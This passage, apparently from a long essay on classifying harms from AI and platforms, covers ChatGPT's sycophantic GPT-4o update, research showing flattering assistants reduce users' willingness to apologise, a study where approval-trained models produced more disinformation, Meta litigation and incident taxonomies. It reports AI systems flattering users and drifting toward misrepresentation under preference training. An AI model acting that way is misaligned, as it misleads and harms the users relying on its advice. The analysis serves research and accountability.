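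All the users were simulated, and the largest model had only 27 billion parameters, so the experiment shows what such training can produce, not how often it does so in real products. But it also shows why an average rating is a weak safety test. In a later analysis that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's users. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and their ratings would hardly move the average even if the new version seriously harmed them.

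El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that compete for an audience. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played 20 different people, who compared pairs of messages and chose the ones they preferred. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, on the audience's reasons as well. They told the models to stay truthful. A stronger model then checked the results for harmful content, with these rates before and after the second kind of training:

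| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

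Nine of the ten rates rose. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. In the other model, disinformation on the same task fell. Qwen's sales pitches also became less accurate. They won only about half a percentage point more than an even share of comparisons, so the misrepresentation brought little advantage in that case.

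People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This is good evidence that its persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real ones, but little evidence about the harms. In training, each model's own drafts competed with one another, so the experiment resembles OpenAI's use of approval data more than a race between companies, although El and Zou present it as a warning about such a race.

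### What flattering advice does to people

The GPT-4o update was too short-lived for anyone to run a controlled study of its users. The best evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with people who gave advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the people did, and took the user's side in 51% of disputes where members of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. These models belong to GPT-4o's generation, so the rates don't describe the assistants of late 2026.

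The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those with the flattering assistant rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

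Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A company that chose between the two assistants by asking users which they liked would choose the one that made users less willing to apologise. Users may not notice, because the flattery often sounds neutral. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

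The experiments had no neutral assistant for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and the study didn't check whether they did it.

It is also unclear how much agreement is too much. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng called sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of rewards based on user preference, but questioned the study's methods. The researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Someone who asks an assistant to proofread a letter about a quarrel may not want its opinion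 on who was right. A developer can't easily turn a rule against sycophancy into a test before deciding which of these roles the assistant has.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI had good reason to expect that user feedback would push its model towards flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. Sharma and colleagues published their results in 2023, and Williams and colleagues published theirs in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

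OpenAI could not tell from any of this how large the effect would be in this update. In the worked example, the same slight bias among raters produces agreement 41% or 93% of the time, depending on how strongly training optimizes for their ratings, so a developer who knows about the bias still has to measure how often the trained model agrees.

OpenAI could have measured the increase in sycophancy by giving the old and new versions the same questions and comparing how often each agreed with a user's mistake. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that such a test might miss flattery aimed at a few susceptible people. But the April update flattered so many users that complaints began almost at once, and even a simple test would probably have caught it. OpenAI did not foresee the size of the effect because it had not made this measurement part of its release process, although the means to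 measure it had existed for about three years.

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She was talking about the risks of training chatbots to keep people coming back, which staff had debated in 2020 when another company used OpenAI's technology for artificial companions. Her statement is evidence that people at OpenAI knew about this kind of harm, but it doesn't show that the managers who approved HH expected it from that version.

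### Which facts would decide the classification

On the fault view, OpenAI gave user approval too much weight and failed to validate the result. The programmer Willison (2025) treated the episode as a fault when he compared OpenAI's second account of it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". The system view would emphasise that each change looked beneficial alone and that users rewarded the flattery. On the design-choice view, OpenAI launched the product because users liked it, despite a warning from its own testers.

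To help determine whether the cause was a faulty part or a harmful combination, OpenAI could train eight versions of the model, one for each way of including or omitting the three changes (user feedback, memory and fresher data). If all the versions with the feedback reward, and only those, were sycophantic, the reward would be the faulty part. If the sycophancy appeared only when all three changes were present, it would be emergent. The public accounts differ, since OpenAI suspected the combination, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams identified the weight on user feedback as the cause. In either case, OpenAI could end the harm by itself, and did, so the update was not a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

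The view that the harm was a design choice depends on what the people who approved the launch had read. "Slightly off" is a vague warning, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which suggests that it had not knowingly accepted the result. Evidence that those managers received messages before 24 April describing the flattery as harmful would make this view much stronger. On the public evidence, the launch looks more like a validation failure than a decision to accept a known harm.

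The version that OpenAI restored, a late March update that staff called GG, is harder to excuse. On 27 April, the day before OpenAI began restoring it, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored it anyway because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If knowing about a side effect makes it a choice, then GG's remaining flattery was a design choice from that point, at least until OpenAI had a better version ready. Whether the company also chose the more serious harms depends on what it knew about them. Altman had received strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

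In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal doesn't show that anyone decided to bring the flattery back. OpenAI had already committed to testing every new version for sycophancy, so if it chose to release a version that scored worse because that version brought more users back, the added flattery would be a design choice from release.

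## What courts have found about platform design and company knowledge

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions comes from its own accounts and from staff who spoke to reporters. Lawsuits can produce better evidence of what a company knew, because courts can order it to hand over internal research and messages, and lawyers can question its managers under oath. Hoffmann relied mostly on press reports, and so had to assume that harms were unintentional when the intent was unclear. In March 2026 two American juries saw internal records from Meta in cases about harm to young users, and both found against the company.

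### Manufacturing defects and design defects

Under product liability law, a product can be defective even if it matches its specification. If a ladder's plan makes the base too narrow, every ladder built to that plan has a design defect, which corresponds to a faulty specification. The one ladder in ten thousand that leaves the factory with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the plan. This corresponds to a malfunction.

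In many American states, someone who claims a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, so the category doesn't cover every product that hurts someone. A sharp kitchen knife can cut people, for example, but a blunt one would not be a reasonable alternative. A design defect need not be a design choice in the sense used so far, since the maker of an unstable ladder may not have known that it was unstable.

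The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, whether people install it or use it over the internet. A manufacturer is liable if its product lacks the safety that people can reasonably expect and this causes harm, including medically recognised harm to mental health. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it keeps learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces in an update.

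A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so a manager would gain nothing by avoiding the research. But the directive doesn't cover some of the harms discussed earlier. Discrimination alone isn't grounds for a claim, so a woman who never saw a job advertisement on Facebook would have to rely on equality law.

### The questions in K.G.M. v. Meta

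The first American trial over social media addiction to reach a jury, K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since before she reached its minimum age of 13. She said the platforms had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, notifications and videos that play automatically (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

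She sued for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The jury answered yes to seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta.

| Question, in shortened form | What a "yes" establishes |
|---|---|
| Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram? | Meta took too little care |
| Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | It contributed to her harm, perhaps along with other causes |
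| Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was probably dangerous for minors? | Meta could at least have foreseen the danger |
| Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this? | Meta could not assume that users would protect themselves |
| Did Meta fail to warn adequately? | Its warnings fell short |
| Would a reasonable company have warned users or told them how to use the platform safely? | Silence was not normal prudence |
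| Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | Better warnings could have made a difference |

The jury also found YouTube negligent. The vote was 10–2, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports an award of $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of each and Google, which owns YouTube, for 30%. Meta's share was therefore $4.2 million. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal on 10 July.

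None of the seven questions put to the jury concerned a product defect, and the correct answer to the third would be yes even if Meta had not known but should have. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) went further than the jury's answers, describing the verdict as a finding that social media apps should count as defective products and that executives knew the apps were addictive.

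Negligence falls between an unforeseeable side effect and a design choice. A negligent company has not taken enough care, but it may not have wanted or even expected the harm. The legal term is broader than Scott and Yampolskiy's "negligent" category, which excludes any harm that somebody foresaw. In law, a driver who never checks the mirror is negligent, and so is one who sees a cyclist and takes a chance. A finding of negligence alone therefore doesn't establish whether a company foresaw the harm, which someone classifying harms by knowledge would need to know.

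On a second form, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* for damages, the jurors found clear and convincing evidence that Meta and its co-defendant had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". In California, malice can mean intent to injure someone or despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The form had no question about which meaning the jurors had in mind.

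In the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers quote Kuhl's June ruling as finding substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of minors. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), a more neutral summary, confirms that Kuhl thought the evidence supported punitive damages.

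Consciously disregarding a danger requires being aware of it, so this finding comes close to Critch and Russell's "willful indifference", and to a design choice. The finding does not show which feature the jurors meant or when Meta became aware of the danger, so no one could use the verdict to classify, for example, the harm from autoplay in 2017. If an appeal court struck out the punitive damages but left the rest, only the finding of negligence would remain.

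### Whether design can be separated from content

Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kuhl allowed the case to proceed only on the design and operation of the apps. According to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, the jury instructions ruled out liability for showing or "recommending" other people's content. The verdict therefore concerns features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and is not a finding that ranking posts for engagement harmed anyone.

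Critics dispute that a platform's design can be separated from its content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick imagines an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. Masnick argues that nobody would become addicted to it, despite the same endless feed, autoplay and notifications, so the content must cause the harm. Masnick also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who finds the line between design and the presentation of content "illusory". According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the companies made a similar argument at trial, claiming that the plaintiff kept watching because of the content rather than the "scroll mechanism".

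The paint example shows that dull content would prevent the harm, but design could still contribute to it. Suppose a teenager gives up on dull videos after 10 minutes, whether or not the feed ends. With entertaining videos, the teenager watches for 40 minutes if the feed ends then and for two hours if it doesn't. The lost sleep then depends on the combination of entertaining videos and an endless feed, which makes it emergent, even though one company controls the feed and could end it after 40 minutes.

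The videos in this example could all be harmless football clips. I think this is the best answer to Masnick, because the complaint is about how long the teenager watches, whatever the clips show. Kuhl took a similar position after the trial, writing that there was evidence of harm from Instagram's design features "regardless of any of the content" (quoted in The American Bazaar, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026).

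The distinction is much harder to draw for recommendations, where the design is the choice of which content to show. Masnick is right that search engines and small forums also make such choices. If every such choice could lead to a lawsuit, small sites would be most at risk because they can least afford lawyers. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns that the theory could help future plaintiffs even if Meta wins its appeal.

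### What Meta's own research showed

New Mexico's case against Meta had two stages. In the first, a jury found in March that the company had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The question was whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, the jury had to estimate how many under-18s in the state used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of those risks. The penalty therefore reflects misleading statements, and the jury did not have to decide how many young people the platforms' design had hurt.

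Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), dated 6 August, he found, based partly on the company's internal records, that Meta had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's young people.

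| Date | What Meta's records contained | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A report that, according to witnesses, called autoplay, endless scroll and some notifications "addictive-like" | How many people the features harmed |
| June 2019 | A finding that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers | The share of teenagers in recommendations to other adults |
| May 2020 | A presentation linking fewer notifications to less time spent, and describing teenagers as "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward | Whether managers acted on it |
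| August 2022 | Signs of problematic use in 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a week, and late-night use that probably displaced sleep in 7.4% | How much of this the design caused |
| June 2023 | A presentation stating that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms" | Whether another ranking would have served them better |

Lawyers chose these records from a much larger collection, so they may give a one-sided picture. Hindsight is less of a problem than it would be with a single worried memo, because several of the records are measurements Meta's own researchers made at the time. The records are good evidence that people at Meta knew many teenagers were using Instagram in unhealthy ways, but weaker evidence that the managers responsible for a particular feature knew it was causing that use.

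The documents shown in Los Angeles had more to do with motive. In one, staff wrote that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. These records show that Meta wanted young users, including some below its own minimum age, but they don't show that it knew the product hurt them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the plaintiff's lawyers had mischaracterised the documents and that safety had always been a priority. He argued that people who had a bad experience would stop using the product. This would be true only if people could easily stop, which the plaintiff denied.

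TechRadar's *Facebook is annoying as hell* argues that nobody understood how harmful these tools would be to young people when Meta built them. That may well be true, and if so, the early harm was an unforeseen side effect, but it doesn't excuse harm after 2018. If managers read the August 2022 figures and left late-night notifications unchanged, any sleep teenagers lost to those notifications from then on resulted from a design choice.

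Instagram's recommendations to groomers involved both misuse and software that worked as designed. An adult who uses Instagram to find children is misusing it, but the software's purpose was to predict which accounts a person would engage with, and it did. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests", including an interest in little girls. Classifying such a case only as misuse would leave out the software's role, which Meta could change.

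Meta also pointed to its safety work. Biedscheid accepted that it had made significant improvements for teenagers during the lawsuit, and he based many of his orders on its proposals. Meta expressed surprise that teenagers used its AI chatbots in ways it had not intended, but Biedscheid called that behaviour foreseeable. Meta had itself told the court how often teenagers evade its safety tools.

### The dispute over causation

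At the Los Angeles trial, Meta blamed the plaintiff's difficult home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. After the verdict, it said teenage mental health is too complex to link to one app. The jury could accept much of this and still find Meta liable, because a substantial factor in causing harm need not be the main one.

In New Mexico, three of Meta's expert witnesses testified that scientific studies do not definitively show that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh surveys, experiments and doctors' testimony together. One of the state's experts, Zachary Ward, estimated that 1 in 10 of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. They made up 21% of the children with any mental health concern. The two figures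 imply that nearly half of the age group had a concern, so the definition must have been broad.

Estimates like these depend on how much of a statistical association is causal. In a 2023 survey, New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than the others to have symptoms of depression. If 100 of every 1,000 lighter users had symptoms, 136 of every 1,000 heavy users would. If heavy use causes the whole difference, it accounts for 36 of those 136 cases, or 26%. If half the difference arises because depressed teenagers spend more time online, heavy use accounts for 18 cases, or 13%.

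Ward adjusted for other factors in the survey and prioritized studies with strong designs. Another witness for the state, Jean Twenge, cited experiments in which people who quit or cut back on social media became less lonely and depressed. This evidence supports the claim that social media causes some of the harm, but the exact percentages are less certain. The percentages also cover social media in general, not just Instagram, which American teenagers are less likely to use every day than YouTube or TikTok. The feed experiments described earlier don't resolve this either, since they mostly measured political attitudes in adults.

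Biedscheid could find Meta liable without determining exactly how much of the harm it caused, because New Mexico law only requires a cause to be a significant link to the harm, and it may act in combination with other causes. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who should help remedy the harm, but a researcher who wants to know how much harm one feature caused needs stronger evidence.

### A remedy that left the algorithms alone

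During the trial, Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and the harm to children as the pollution. Harm from a system that meets its specification is better described as pollution, or as what economists call an externality, than as an accident.

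A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for a 15-year programme, but he limited it to five years and reduced the amount because other companies shared responsibility. Meta must also stop most notifications to under-18s at night and during school hours, hide their "like" counts by default, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* noted that the company had no deadline for introducing the measures and planned to appeal.

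Biedscheid granted no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms. He called the state's requests vague and thought granting them would probably violate Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. He also declined to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because Meta's competitors use them too and were not before the court. Restricting one company might have damaged it while its rivals kept using these features, a kind of problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural. Biedscheid left the matter to legislators and regulators.

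He still concluded that the algorithms' recommended connections between adults and teenagers did the most significant harm in cases of sexual exploitation, and he exempted WhatsApp partly because it doesn't recommend people or content. He also barred Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to them. That order limits what the algorithm may do but doesn't set its objective.

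### The settlement with 47 states

A larger case against Meta reached trial in Oakland, California, in August. More than 40 state attorneys general had accused the company of deliberately designing addictive features and contributing to a mental health crisis, according to PBS News' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. In a separate complaint, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) alleged that Meta chose to keep algorithms it knew promoted harmful material to teenagers.

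On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Ruwitch called the promised changes to Instagram and Facebook "sweeping" (*Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The settlement ended the trial without a verdict on what Meta knew or what its platforms had caused, so the states' claims remain allegations. The size of the payment suggests that Meta feared losing, but companies also settle to limit publicity and uncertainty.

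### Assessing risk under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can act without proving what a company knew or intended. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services, including risks to children and to mental well-being. They must take reasonable steps to reduce these risks, which may mean changing how they recommend content. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

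A platform has to do this whether the risk comes from a malfunction, from misuse or from a feature that works as intended. The Act avoids the arguments over classification that took up much of the American trials, but regulators still have to show that a platform's assessment or remedies fell short.

In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, and said that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm they might do. It also said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings and can still reply to the evidence before any final decision.

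The duty to assess risks also creates a record of what a company knew and when. A company could reveal less by keeping its assessments vague, but doing so may itself violate the Act.

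## How incident taxonomies and reporting rules sort these cases

Most harms from AI systems never reach a court that can demand a company's internal records. Journalists, campaigners or researchers report them, and public databases collect the reports. Anyone counting the harms then has to sort the reports into categories, usually knowing far less about each case than the Los Angeles jurors knew about Instagram. The categories affect whether a harm from a system that met its specification is counted as a failure or as a deliberate act, and sometimes whether it is counted at all.

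### Expected and unexpected outcomes

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered more than 1,600 risks from 65 earlier classifications. They coded each risk by what caused it (a human or an AI system), when it arose (before or after deployment) and whether it was intentional. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. They coded intent as "other" when the source did not make it clear.

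Under this definition, a foreseen side effect can count as intentional. Once the revision app's head of product had read the results of the March experiment, the pupils' lost sleep was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even though nobody at the company wanted pupils to lose sleep.

The repository's examples suggest a narrower meaning of "intentional". Its intentional example is an AI system that someone programs to deceive people or to show bias, where the harm is the aim. Its unintentional example is a system that picks up biases from incomplete training data, where the harm is unexpected. The lost sleep from the revision app was neither the aim nor a surprise. A coder who followed the definition would call it intentional, but one who followed the examples could reasonably choose either code.

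The definition also leaves open whose goal and whose expectations count. In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, the language models wrote plans that warned against price wars, so high prices were an expected outcome if the relevant goal is the one in those plans. If it is the firm's goal, whether high prices were expected depends on what its managers thought the software would do, and they may not have considered this.

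The AI Incident Database now includes these codes, which a language model assigned automatically. In mid-2026, its *MIT* page listed 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones and 12 others. These proportions are quite different from those for the risks in the repository.

| Intent code | Share of risks in the repository | Share of coded incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 34% | 42% |
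| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Other | 31% | 1% |

Some of the drop in "other" makes sense. A warning about a risk may cover both intentional and unintentional harm, whereas an incident has already happened in one of those ways. But news reports often leave out what a company expected, so 12 unclear cases out of 988 seems far too few. The classifier probably labeled many unclear cases "unintentional" or "intentional" on little evidence.

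The count of 416 intentional incidents doesn't measure how many people wanted to do harm, either. The database places 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, so even if all of those are coded as intentional, at least 133 intentional incidents fall in other categories. The code does not separate incidents among these that may involve products someone built to cause harm from those that may be side effects somebody expected and accepted.

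### One code for a long episode

The AI Incident Database covers the health tool that predicted costs in *Incident 124*, which lists Optum as the developer. It classifies the harm as unfair discrimination, caused unintentionally by AI after deployment.

The classification "unintentional" fits the evidence up to 2019. Classifying the cause as "AI" is harder to defend, because the repository counts a risk as human when it comes from a decision such as choosing poor training data, and choosing cost as the label was the same kind of decision.

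The entry has one date, 24 October 2019, and one intent code. Allmendinger and colleagues, following the database's practice, treat an ongoing episode as a single incident and count later lawsuits and investigations as part of it. If a hospital's staff read the study in 2019 and were still using the old label in 2021, they would have expected the disparity, but the patients they passed over would still belong to an entry marked "unintentional".

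Facebook's 2018 ranking change raises the same difficulty. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 164*, company researchers allegedly found that the heavy weight on reshared posts had pushed publishers towards outrage. The entry therefore covers both harm that Facebook may not have expected in January 2018 and any harm that continued after its staff had described the problem, so either intent code would fit only part of that period.

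### How well coders agree about intent

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the automatic coding. Two experts each classified 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on labels. Eight language models classified the same incidents.

Before the discussion, the experts' agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The models did best on the codes for cause, timing and intent. All eight models matched the experts' agreed labels more often than the experts had first matched each other.

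This agreement figure pools the codes for timing, cause and intent, so it could be high even if coders often disagree about intent. Timing is very easy to code, because the database marks 958 of its 988 coded incidents as arising after deployment. A coder who always chose "after deployment" would match the database 97% of the time. Suppose two coders agree on the timing of all 10 incidents, on the cause of 8 and on the intent of 5. Their pooled agreement is 23 out of 30, or 77%, even though their agreement on intent is no better than tossing coins.

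High agreement wouldn't show that the codes were correct either, because the experts were instructed to rely only on the reports in the database. If there was an internal warning but the newspaper article doesn't mention it, two careful readers will probably agree that the harm was unintentional, and both will be wrong.

### Failure as a departure from intended function

Some schemes classify incidents by how the system failed, regardless of anyone's intent. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. It takes the term "failure mode" from safety engineering, where it means the specific way a system departs from its intended function. Read literally, this definition would exclude every system that did what it was supposed to do.

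The researchers coded each incident by the mechanism most directly involved in the harm, whether technical, organisational or related to how people used the system.

| Group of failure modes | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and context | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

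The most common single code, with 398 incidents, was "violation of contextual norms". It covers systems that breach the expectations of a particular setting, such as those about safety or suitability for children. For example, Snap's chatbot, My AI, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues code this as a norm violation rather than a model defect. Another 146 incidents involved people relying too much on a system, or a design that misleadingly made it seem human.

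Many of these cases look more like a poor specification, or an unsuitable setting, than a malfunction. In one case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that a conversation can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold, so such a chatbot could pass a test of individual replies. The coders blamed the model's technical performance in fewer than one case in six, but a reader who saw only the safety-engineering definition might think that all 1,331 systems had malfunctioned.

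Two coders independently classified 150 of the incidents, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failure modes, which means the coders disagreed about failure modes a third as much as chance would predict. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

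Coders disagreed most about whether a case broke a contextual norm or a rule or regulation, and about whether a use was improper or malicious. The second distinction determines whether a case counts as unintended harm or misuse. More training might help, but coders still would not know what a user was thinking.

### Looking for a technical cause

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed the GMF (goals, methods and failures) scheme for finding the technical causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database. An annotator first records what the system was for, such as translation, and looks up earlier incidents involving the same goal. The annotator uses these and some technical knowledge to infer how engineers probably built the system, and then what probably went wrong.

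Outsiders seldom know the exact cause, so the annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential" and attaches the passage of the report that supports it. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were marked "potential". The same marks would improve an intent code. For example, a coder could mark as "potential" the claim that Facebook's managers expected more outrage by 2019, then change the mark to "known" if a later court document confirmed it.

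According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known cause, found in 68 incidents, is generalisation failure, in which a system performs poorly on cases unlike those it learned from. The next four are unsafe exposure or access, lack of transparency, biased data and the generation of misinformation. A wrong objective is not among the top five, although the scheme allows for faults in a system's specification.

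This doesn't show that wrong objectives are rare, because journalists seldom report what quantity a system maximised. The method may also repeat early guesses. If the first annotators of an incident involving a recommendation system blame biased data, later annotators will find that label when they look up similar incidents.

The GMF scheme works less well when no component failed. An annotator of the German petrol station case would have to look for a technical failure in two pricing programs that were both raising profits as intended. In the first batch of annotations, annotators listed an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident, which suggests that people who look for such causes usually find some.

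### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues avoid some of these problems with a code for how people were using the system. An incident is "within purpose" if someone was using the system for its evident purpose, including when the harm came from the system's "errors, bias or design". It is "misuse" if the use fell outside that purpose.

A coder can often apply this rule from a news report without guessing what a manager knew. But it classifies every version of the Mill Lane story as within purpose except the one with the dispatcher's false road closures, so it doesn't separate malfunctions, side effects and design choices.

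The study mainly aimed to find out which harms companies disclose. American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents involving such companies to see whether the company had mentioned that type of risk in its filings, either before the incident or in the next report after it.

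The filings covered 67% of the study's "system failures," in which a system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack. They covered only 2% of social system harms, which damage the information people share, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For 165 of the 169 social system harms, the company never disclosed that type of risk.

Companies might disclose more system failures simply because they have more of them. To check, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms in advance, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. The gap also appeared within individual companies. Microsoft, for example, had disclosed 60% of its system failures in advance and none of its social system harms.

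These categories are not evidence that companies disclose malfunctions but not harms from systems that work, because social system harms include propaganda and mass surveillance, which are often misuse. The cost tool belongs to neither category, since its harm counts as discrimination.

How a harm is grouped also depends on how much the coder knows. When a political campaign spreads a fake image, the codebook classifies it as disinformation, a social system harm. If nobody can identify who spread it, the codebook classifies it as false information, which the study counts as a system failure. Like Hoffmann's rule for doubtful cases, this moves harms out of the deliberate categories when evidence is missing.

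Allmendinger and colleagues offer a better explanation: companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A person hurt in a car crash can sue, but someone whose local newspaper has lost its readers to a change in search rankings usually can't. The study did not measure what incidents cost companies, so this remains an inference. If it is right, settlements such as Meta's with 47 states should lead companies to disclose more of these harms in their filings.

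The coding was more consistent than that of the child-related incidents. Two of Anthropic's language models classified the same sample, and their agreement was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk and 0.73 to 0.80 on whether the harm arose in the system's own behaviour, in people's interaction with it or in society more widely. Models from the same company could share mistakes, but one of them also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents (0.92). The study used a different statistic from Jiao and colleagues, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

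### The case for coding harm alone

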